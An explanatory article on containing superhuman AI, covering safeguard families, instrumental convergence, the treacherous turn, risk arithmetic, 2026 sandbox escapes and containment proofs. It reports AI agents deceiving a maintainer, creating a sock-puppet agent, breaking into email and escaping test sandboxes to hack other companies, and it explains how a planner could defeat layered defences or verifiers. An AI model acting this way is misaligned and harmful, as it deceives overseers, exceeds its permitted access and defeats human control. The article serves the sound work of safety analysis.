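# Strategies for keeping humanity safe from superhuman AI: containment, coexistence and permanent protection

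## The problem: keeping safe from a system more capable than its controllers

Strategies for keeping humanity safe from superhuman AI are proposals for living alongside an artificial system that can out-think the people in charge of it. Designers usually keep a machine safe by working out how it might fail, building safeguards around it, and switching it off when something goes wrong. This depends on the designers foreseeing more than the machine can. A system better than its designers at planning, persuasion and computer security could anticipate both the safeguards and the attempt to switch it off. Researchers have proposed very different responses. Some would lock such a system away, some would train it to defer to people or to care about them, and others would bargain with it, have one AI police the rest, or ban building it altogether. Each proposal must be judged on whether it still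 works when the AI is the more capable party, and whether it can last.

### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Some definitions are stricter. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the technology, requires superiority "in all capacities", including military and economic ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also records a usage under which the system must outdo the combined intelligence of humanity. The choice of definition matters less for safety than it might seem, because a system could escape human control by beating people at only a few skills, such as finding holes in software or persuading its operators.

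The controllers are the people or institutions meant to decide what an AI system does. Today they are usually companies, and one day they may be governments. Containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever it wants. Alignment means making its aims fit what people want, so that nobody has to hold it back. Coexistence means humans living in lasting safety beside an AI they could not overpower, which might rest on the AI's goodwill or on its interests. Permanent protection means keeping the total risk of failure bounded over all future time. Failure here means takeover, in which an AI system gains power over humanity that humans cannot take back. In this literature, "wants" and "aims" describe the outcomes a system's behaviour steers towards and imply nothing about feelings. A chess program wants to win in the sense that its moves steer towards checkmate whatever the opponent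 does.

MIRI expects machines to pass the human level rather than settle near it, partly because of precedent and partly because of hardware. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times the chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. AI systems may also help to improve their successors, which would then be better at improving theirs. The hardware differences make a ceiling at exactly the human level look unlikely. The Go example is weaker evidence of how fast AI would progress in other fields,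 because a program can play itself millions of times and see who won each game, while few questions in science or politics can be scored so clearly.

### Two kinds of safeguard

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided safeguards into two families. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by shutting it in a "box" with few channels to the outside, surrounding it with incentives, stunting its abilities, or setting tripwires that halt it at signs of trouble. Motivation selection shapes its goals. Developers might specify the goals directly, keep them modest in scope, have the system work out what people would want on reflection, or enhance a mind that already has decent motives. Bostrom recommended capability control only as a supplement to motivation selection. A box has to hold even as the system inside gets better at escaping, and tighter restrictions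 make the system less useful.

Most of the main proposals are clearly either capability control or motivation selection. Isolating a system from networks and people is the purest form of capability control. Wildlife managers also use capability control, with fences and tranquilliser darts, but they are cleverer than the animals. With superhuman AI, humans would be in the animals' position, as in the familiar comparison of future humans with gorillas, which survive at our discretion. Domestication, in which one species manages the survival and reproduction of another for its own benefit, is motivation selection by breeding. Applied to AI, it would mean keeping the tame systems and discarding the others. Its characteristic failure would be AI systems going feral, copying themselves and competing without human selection, which on one view would give them selfish drives. The computer scientist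 Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also focus on motives. Russell would have a machine remain unsure what people want, so that it has a reason to defer to them. Hinton would have it care for people as a mother does for her baby.

Bargaining fits the scheme less well, because it changes what the AI gains by cooperating but leaves its aims and abilities as they are. Bostrom classed incentives as capability control, but they work only on a system with something to gain or lose, so the controllers still need to know a good deal about its motives. Under prohibition, the system isn't built, and the problem becomes controlling the companies and states that might build one. A guardian AI, meaning an AI system with the power to stop other dangerous AI systems, uses both families. Someone has to get the guardian's motives right, and the guardian then exercises capability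 control over every other system.

### Why greater capability changes the problem

A weak machine with the wrong aims is a nuisance that its controllers notice and correct. The worry about a strong one starts from what Bostrom named instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The program's goal doesn't include gaining power, but it can't finish the proof if it is switched off, extra computers would speed up the work, and anyone who might rewrite its goal threatens the proof too. The same reasoning applies to goals such as curing a disease or earning money.

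The more a system can do, the smaller the share of goals for which shutdown is the best option. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the system reach any of nine others. If each goal is a random ranking of these ten outcomes, shutdown comes first for one goal in ten. If a more capable system can reach 999 other outcomes by staying on, shutdown comes first for one in a thousand.

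Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, however. They train it to behave in particular ways, which can include complying with a shutdown order. The argument also assumes a system that ranks outcomes and plans towards them. This assumption fits poorly with a program that answers one question at a time. It fits much better with an agent that works for days on a single task, which is the kind of system AI companies are now trying to sell. Instrumental convergence is best read as a tendency to expect unless someone has deliberately trained it away, not as proof that every advanced AI will seek power.

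An incident from 2026 illustrates the problem on a small scale. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an account by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, of a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user vouching for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. Deception and unauthorised access were means to finish the task, so the agent need not have wanted power to act this way. The institute found out, so the episode is stronger evidence of a motive for concealment than of skill at it.

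A capable system with wrong aims would do better to behave well than to attempt clumsy concealment. While its controllers can still retrain it or shut it down, cooperation serves its aims better than a revolt that would fail. Once a revolt could succeed, that reason to cooperate no longer holds. Bostrom called the switch from cooperation to revolt the treacherous turn, and its possibility makes good behavior weaker evidence of good aims. Suppose the controllers initially think there is a 10% chance that a system is only biding its time. If such a system would pass every test exactly as a well-meaning one would, the estimate should still be 10% after a thousand clean tests. If it would slip once in a thousand tests on average, a thousand clean results would lower the estimate to about 4%. Testing works only to the extent that the system makes mistakes, and more capable systems make fewer of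 them.

This difficulty already partly affects ordinary evaluations. In March 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little danger of sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion but saw a risk that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, had weakened the alignment results. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incident. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These views are compatible, because good behaviour from a model too weak to overcome its controllers is weak evidence of how a more capable one would behave.

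Watching the system more closely would not be enough either. In a lecture that Field covered, Hinton compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to "a five-year-old child" put in charge of a very tough adult. Computer scientists have also proved that, on idealised assumptions, no general procedure can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence.

### What "permanent" demands

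Let the yearly risk *h* be the chance that a working safeguard fails permanently in a given year, if it has held until then. If *h* stays constant, the safeguard's chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, which approaches zero as *t* grows for any *h* above zero. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of lasting a century is about 37%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in 23,000. Cutting the risk to 0.1% only makes the decline take about ten times as long, so the chance of lasting a thousand years is then about 37%.

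A safeguard has a chance of lasting forever if its yearly risk of failure falls fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for the first ten years, 0.5% for the next ten, 0.25% for the ten after that, and so on. The yearly risks add up to 20%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 82%. In general, that chance is above zero exactly when the yearly risks, added up over all future time, have a finite sum (provided no single year makes failure certain). A risk of 1/(99 + *t*) in year *t* also starts at 1% and keeps falling, to 0.5% after a century and 0.1% after nine, but its sum is infinite. The chance of surviving through year *t* is then 99/(99 + *t*), which falls toward zero.

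| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, then falling as 1/(99 + *t*) | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every century | 37% | 13% | 13% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, more than half of all the risk there will ever be falls in the first ten years. Permanent protection therefore depends mostly on getting through an early dangerous period and then reducing the yearly risk quickly. The two families of safeguard differ in how their risk changes over time. A box with a yearly risk of 1% against this year's system will have a higher one against next year's, so the risk of containment rises unless the contained system stops becoming more capable. With motivation selection, the danger may come early instead. By instrumental convergence, an AI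 has a reason to protect its aims from change, which would lower the later risk if those aims are right, but it has the same reason to protect wrong aims.

Adding safeguards reduces risk less than multiplying their failure rates would imply, because of common-cause failures, in which a single event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once. Two independent safeguards that each fail one year in a hundred would fail together one year in ten thousand. If a common-cause failure also occurs one year in a thousand, the yearly risk rises to about 0.11%, and adding more safeguards with the same weakness cannot bring it below 0.1%. A superintelligence trying to escape would itself be a common cause, since it could probe every safeguard for a shared flaw.

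The formula treats *h* as known, but in practice nobody knows it. Suppose a safeguard has a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of having a 2% risk of failure each year. The average risk at the outset is 1% a year, but the chance of surviving forever is 50%. An estimate of 1% a year therefore does not make eventual failure certain, but any chance of permanent survival depends on the possibility that the true risk is zero or falling quickly toward zero.

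### Where things stand in late 2026

The strongest AI systems are highly capable but uneven. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already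 crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic's estimate of the risk from its own models has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the new rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.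 They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light. It drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Limited capability is the one protection certain to weaken as models improve, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

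Christiano, who helped to develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, expects the change soon. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and of meaningful risk within six to twelve months. Christiano argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave no figure for "high", at least in Field's account, but even a 10% chance over three years would be a yearly risk of about 3.5%. Forecasts like this rely on judgement because there is little else to base them on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months, let alone permanently.

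Many people reject the premise. Amadori and colleagues group many of them under a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will do a large share of human work faster and more cheaply but will not overturn the economic and military order or cause human extinction. On this view, the dangers are unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation. Its adherents tend to expect slower progress, which METR's results count against. The rest is harder to dismiss, since nobody has shown how readily skill at software and research translates into control of factories, armies or people. Other doubts concern how the subject is discussed. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, considers the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but counts three major incidents in which agents evaded containment. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, understands why the mainstream wrote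 the danger off as fantasy, given that the companies issuing the warnings are open to accusations of marketing, blame-shifting and seeking favourable regulation. That is a good reason to discount the companies' warnings, and equally their assurances that the risk is low.

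## Isolation: the October 2026 call for containment standards

The most direct way to contain an AI system is to isolate it by running it on machines with no connection to outside networks and controlling everything that passes in or out. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. According to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026), Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during testing, Google's into three companies, and one of Meta's into another. On 13 October, 420 scientists responded with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which asks for isolation first and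 common standards after that.

### What the scientists asked for

The signatories come from 34 countries, according to Reuters (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). They include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, who have both also backed a ban on developing superintelligence. Many others, such as the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh, work on computer security rather than AI. David Lie, a signatory at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that the drafters had first talked with people in both fields (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

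The signatories accept that the break-ins can be read as evidence for the importance of alignment or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Without choosing between these readings, they ask for both better alignment and stronger sandboxes. A sandbox is a closed-off software environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside it. An air gap goes further by removing the network connection altogether.

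Their first recommendation covers every organisation that develops, deploys or tests "cyber-capable" models, meaning models able to carry out cyberattacks. These organisations should adopt high-assurance containment at once and "initially default to airgapping". The signatories intend complete isolation to be temporary. They want an international body, set up in consultation with governments and with experts from both fields, to standardise safe ways of giving models more access than an air gap allows, including access to the internet. Organisations would also have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a registry of them, and the reports would eventually become public.

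Reuters also reports that the researchers want independent oversight and consider voluntary commitments by the industry insufficient. Neither phrase is in the letter, though a body that receives compulsory reports would be a form of oversight. The letter doesn't specify which models count as cyber-capable, how long the initial isolation should last, or who would compel a company that refused. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a stronger body, an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, evaluation and the release of models. The body proposed in the letter would set standards and keep records, but developers would not need its permission for anything.

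### Bad engineering, or a sign of what is coming?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable", and blamed poor oversight and system design. He said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise held OpenAI's management responsible for the July break-in.

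LeCun's remark about the agents is true in the sense that they were pursuing the task people had set them. But no human had told them to attack another company. They arrived at that themselves as a means of completing the task, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. LeCun and the people he accuses of paranoia could agree on every fact of the incident and still disagree about what to expect from a stronger model.

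Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, also blames the engineering, but draws more demanding conclusions. Khlaaf once worked on safety at OpenAI and has audited systems of the kind used in nuclear power plants, whose operators often physically disconnect critical computers from the internet. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that the technology industry's idea of safety is very different from a nuclear plant's. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argued that when a badly built reactor runs out of control, as the one at Chernobyl did, people conclude that its builders and operators were negligent, not that the reactor was superintelligent. She says talk of models with intentions of their own is convenient for the companies because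 it makes the product look powerful and the management look blameless.

Khlaaf does not expect an AI takeover. She argues that people who do expect one should be the first to demand nuclear-level regulation, and says she made this case while at OpenAI. She wants governments to impose audits like those in aviation, nuclear power and finance. An AI company would not choose its auditor or decide what the auditor may see, and the audit would cover the company's practices as well as its models.

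The nuclear comparison is hard to fault as a standard for today's companies, but it is less reliable as a guide to superintelligence. A reactor does not look for weaknesses in its containment building, so engineers can list the ways it might fail and expect the list to stay roughly the same. The electricity a reactor produces also cannot persuade anyone of anything, whereas an AI system produces information that people read and act on. An operator who cuts every cable therefore still has to open a channel to get any benefit from the system.

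Others doubt that good practice will be enough. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit that lobbies for the United States to prepare for human-level AI, told Booth that companies should strengthen containment but that people should prepare for a world in which "even best practices aren't really good enough". An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had left sandboxes before, and that the company tries to patch each hole but nobody can patch against everything a creative AI might do. In *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Center for AI Safety expects more escapes unless developers deliberately slow down, because making computer security strong enough for robust containment will probably take years and the models are improving much faster than that.

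The incidents so far cannot settle this. The signatories themselves say the models escaped from "insufficiently sandboxed environments", so the incidents show that weak sandboxes fail, which LeCun and Khlaaf also say, but they are little evidence about well-built ones. If the engineering view is right, break-ins should become rare once companies adopt the practices that other dangerous industries already follow, and should stay rare as the models improve. If Wildeford is right, break-ins will return, from environments that competent auditors had approved. Either way, the companies should build better sandboxes, so the two camps disagree less about what to do in 2026 than the tone of their argument suggests.

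### What the law requires

Two American states have passed laws on reporting AI incidents. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, the law's main provisions require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks, and require the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for reports of "critical safety incidents". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied to any of the 2026 break-ins. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

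Both laws set a high threshold for disclosure. According to Booth's summary, companies must disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. California's legislators also narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law therefore did not oblige OpenAI to disclose the July break-in. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, expects companies to report "only the most grievous incidents". Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it.

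The amendments also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act did add a requirement that incident reports state whether the incident arose from a company's internal use of a model, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains. This is useful because the most capable models are used inside the company before anyone else has access to them. But the company only has to tell the state after an incident, and as of July 2026, Booth had found no law governing the security of such internal deployments.

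In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House that commits them to voluntary safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement, Reuters reported. Two days before the scientists published their letter, the administration also lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Such outside testing is useful, but it still depends on the companies' consent, which is Khlaaf's complaint about the present arrangements.

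The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in the same week that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and keep those models secure. It is less clear how far these duties apply to a model that a company is still testing outside Europe and has not put on the European market. All the break-ins that Anthropic and Google disclosed happened during tests, so Virkkunen's assessment depends on the least clear part of the law.

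### Layered defence and its arithmetic

Engineers rarely rely on one barrier. They put several in a row so that if one fails, the others still work, an approach called layered defence or defence in depth. Suppose an AI system has to get past five layers, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures are common-cause failures shared by all five, perhaps through a flaw in common software or an assumption that all the designers made. Each layer still fails one time in ten, so a test of any single layer would show no difference. With *p* for a layer's chance of failing, *β* for the common-cause share and *n* for the number of layers, the chance that everything fails together is approximately

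*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)^*n*

For the five layers, the probability that all of them fail is 0.01 + 0.000006, or about one in 100. That is a thousand times higher than in the first calculation, and almost all of it comes from the common cause.

| Number of layers | All failures independent | 1% common-cause | 10% common-cause | 50% common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 19 |
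| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 510 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |

Doubling the layers from five to ten greatly improves the figure for independent layers but barely changes the rest of the table. After the third layer or so, controllers gain more from making the layers different than from adding more. Nuclear engineers use the same model, and the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant showed why they need it. One tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators, which were meant to back each other up.

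These sums assume that layers fail by chance, as they might in a tsunami. A capable adversary can choose its plan, which changes the sums even if the layers are truly independent. Suppose that each layer stops nine out of ten escape plans, and that plans that get past one layer are no more likely than others to get past the next. One plan in 100,000 then defeats all five layers. A system that picks a plan at random will almost certainly fail. But a system that can work out beforehand which plans would succeed has a 63% chance of finding one if it considers 100,000 plans, and is nearly certain to find one if it considers a million. The layers then fail together, even though none has been weakened, because the system selected a plan that defeats them all.

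This argument holds only if the system can judge a plan without trying it, because a failed attempt would alert the controllers. A system that knows little about its surroundings has to guess, and layered defence works well against guesses. Greater capability gradually removes that protection, since a better planner needs less information and makes fewer wrong guesses. It also makes the designers' shared blind spots more dangerous. Five teams can build five different layers and all overlook weaknesses that no human has thought of, and the further a system's abilities exceed theirs, the more of these weaknesses it may find. The layers often share staff too, and if the same few people can overrule several layers, a system that can persuade them can get past all of those layers at once.

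The risk grows as the system improves. Each additional independent layer multiplies the number of plans the system has to consider by ten. If the system's ability to search through plans also grew tenfold in a year, the controllers would need to add another independent layer every year just to keep the yearly risk constant. Even a constant yearly risk eventually ends in failure, so isolation could last only if the defences kept improving faster than that forever.

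The arithmetic also supports the scientists' registry, for a reason the letter does not mention. A single company can hardly measure its own common-cause share. If the true share is a tenth, a company that has recorded ten failures of individual layers has a 35% chance of having seen no common-cause failure, and might conclude that its layers were independent. Among a hundred pooled records, the chance of seeing none is about one in 38,000. Laws that count only disasters and near-disasters will not supply those records. The registry would do better if companies reported a failed layer even when the next one held, but the signatories ask only for incidents "involving containment failure". Even then, the registry would miss failures that nobody noticed, and a more capable system would presumably cause more of those.

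### Vinge's prisoner and the price of isolation

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the classic argument against confinement in the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data connection to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. Vinge thought the prisoner could surely, over some years of their own time, devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally free them, and concluded that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

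At that ratio, the prisoner has a year to think for about every 32 seconds that pass for the masters. If they adjourn for half an hour to discuss a suspicious answer, the prisoner has 57 years to prepare the next one. The argument depends almost entirely on this difference in time, so it also applies to a machine that is no wiser than the masters and understands nothing they could not, as long as it runs fast enough.

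Vinge's argument is weaker than it looks in one respect, because thinking faster does not bring in facts from outside. The masters decide what the prisoner learns about them, and a prisoner who reflects for a million years on very little information may produce many theories and have no way to tell which is right. Experiments outside also run at the world's speed. The masters could even ask one question, get one answer and start again with a fresh copy that remembers nothing. Vinge's conclusion follows most clearly when the masters keep asking for advice and taking it over a long period, which is also the use that would make such a machine worth having.

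An isolated superintelligence can escape through the advice it gives. Its controllers could avoid this particular danger by ignoring everything it told them, but then they would have built it for nothing. Every widening of the channel, up to an open internet connection, lets out more help and more opportunity for harm. A narrow channel limits some kinds of work more than others. A mathematical proof can be long and strange and still be safe to accept, because a simple program can check each step. Advice on running an economy or designing a drug can't be checked this way, so the controllers have to try it or trust it. Isolation is therefore least limiting where people can verify an answer without understanding how the machine found it, and most limiting on the problems for which they would want a superintelligence.

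The *Open Letter* recognises a version of this trade-off. It says the range of actions permitted to any internet-connected model should reflect how well people can predict that those actions will not cause a security failure, an ability it describes as "currently limited". Under this principle, developers would have to tighten restrictions as models become harder to predict. But they have a commercial incentive to loosen them, because they earn more from each additional permitted action when an agent is more capable.

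How much of a burden the air gap would be depends on the term "cyber-capable," which is undefined. Khlaaf pointed out to PBS that the agents in such tests use the same kind of technology as the AI that people use every day. If the term covers every leading general-purpose model, an air gap by default would cut off the customers who reach those models over the internet, and companies would fight it. If it covers only models under test, the burden would be small and the air gap would address the setting where many of the known break-ins occurred, but it would not cover the agents already at work on other people's computers.

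A company that isolates its models also loses ground to one that does not. Vinge expected rules built into a machine's mind to have the same effect, because any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour. A voluntary accord leaves companies that do not isolate their models with this advantage. An international standard could remove it, but only if it bound every developer. The body that the scientists propose could write standards and record failures, but it would have no stated power to make anyone comply.

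## What mathematics and physics say about containing a superintelligence

Before releasing a model from isolation, someone has to judge what it will do. Ideally, they would have a test that gave the right answer about every system. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that a closely related test cannot exist, and some computer scientists have inferred that nobody could contain a superintelligence. Their proof is correct, but it rules out much less than all containment. Physics and information theory also limit both the AI and its controllers.

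### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which is which. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. A program that tries every combination of numbers in turn, and stops only if it finds a counterexample, will run forever. But nobody could be sure of that until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Pierre de Fermat wrote it down. Watching the program run would not have settled the question, because a program that has run for a year might still stop a second later.

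The halting problem is to find one procedure that can always work out, in a finite time, whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that there is no such procedure. If there were one, called *Halts*, a programmer could use it to write another program, *Contrary*. *Contrary* would take the text of any program, use *Halts* to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input, and then do the opposite. Given its own text, *Contrary* would run forever if *Halts* predicted that it would stop, and stop if *Halts* predicted that it would run forever. *Halts* would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

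### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), first posted in an earlier version in 2016, applies this result to AI. Despite its title, the published paper starts by assuming that the superintelligence is in a box it cannot escape. Experts study it there and have to decide whether to let it out, so the argument is about whether they could ever know that it was safe, not whether it could break out.

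1. Suppose there were a procedure, *Harm*, that could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, that runs *T* on *I* with no connection to the outside world and, if *T* finishes, does something that harms humans.
3. *T* can't hurt anyone from in there, so *HaltHarm* is harmful exactly when *T* stops.
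4. Applying *Harm* to *HaltHarm* would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so *Harm* would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The argument works even if nobody runs *HaltHarm*. If *T* searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, *HaltHarm* is harmless because the search never ends. But to classify it correctly, *Harm* would have to determine whether the theorem is true, which took mathematicians three and a half centuries.

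So far this result is about all programs, and a superintelligence is only one of them. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can carry out any computation that any program can, and that at least one of the actions open to it is harmful. They argue that this must be so because a superintelligence and the world it acts on are arbitrarily complex. Predicting what it would do on every possible input is then as hard as predicting what every program would do. The same would be true of an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and that nothing terrible has come of it, but they doubt that this practical safety would extend to a superintelligence.

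Alfonseca and colleagues also warn that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. Their warning rests on a theorem from 1953, when Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. Displaying superintelligence is such a property. But the theorem only rules out a test that works on every program. It also applies to "always plays a legal move in chess", and people judge chess programs confidently by making them play. The practical difficulty in recognising a superintelligence has little to do with Rice's theorem. It is that a system may fail a test of an ability it has, especially if it has a reason to hide that ability.

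### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a test that approves every harmless program and refuses every harmful one. Controllers care much more about refusing the harmful ones, so they can accept a test that refuses some harmless programs if it never approves a harmful one. The crudest such test refuses everything. A better one would run a program on its input in isolation for up to a million steps, approve that run if it finished without doing harm, and refuse it otherwise. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment in a way that excludes both tests, because it requires controllers to permit every harmless action. They conclude that in practice controllers must accept an error rate that may be tiny but is never zero, though the proof is consistent with all of those errors being false alarms.

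A test that lets some harmful programs through is much less reassuring, even if its average error rate is tiny. As with layered defence, a capable adversary could search for the harmful programs that the test misses. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned". No verifier can be right about this model, but a cautious one would reject it. The model would then behave well, so the only mistake would be a false alarm.

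Controllers also don't need to judge every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares the theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, even though particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, have proofs. Engineers likewise prove properties of particular programs, including an operating system. CSER also rejects the bridging assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since designers could build one that does not. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation, but people have reasons for the computations they choose, and few would call people unpredictable in principle.

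The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard prediction can be, also illustrates CSER's point. It asks which of the simple machines with a given number of internal states writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can answer this for every number of states. When the paper appeared, the best known five-state machine stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and researchers had not worked out what about 40 other five-state machines would do. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that the best known machine was indeed the winner. Larger cases keep getting harder, as one would expect from the paper, but the five-state case could be solved even though no general method exists.

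How much a checkable AI could do remains in dispute. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that nobody could use a superintelligence against epidemics or poverty under such restrictions. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering, and they offer no theorem for it. CSER's escape route would still limit AI agents, which now write and run their own code. An agent that could run only code with a proof of safety would be unable to run a lot of useful code.

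Melo and colleagues suggest building safe systems from the bottom up. Designers start with a few components proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They can build infinitely many systems this way, all with that property. Another option is a filter that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless default. No output that the filter rejects gets through, however the model inside works. But it is still difficult to build a filter that can detect harmful outputs, including advice that people could not check themselves. Any proof of safety has the same gap, because it shows that a program meets a specification, and someone still has to write "does not harm humans" as a specification.

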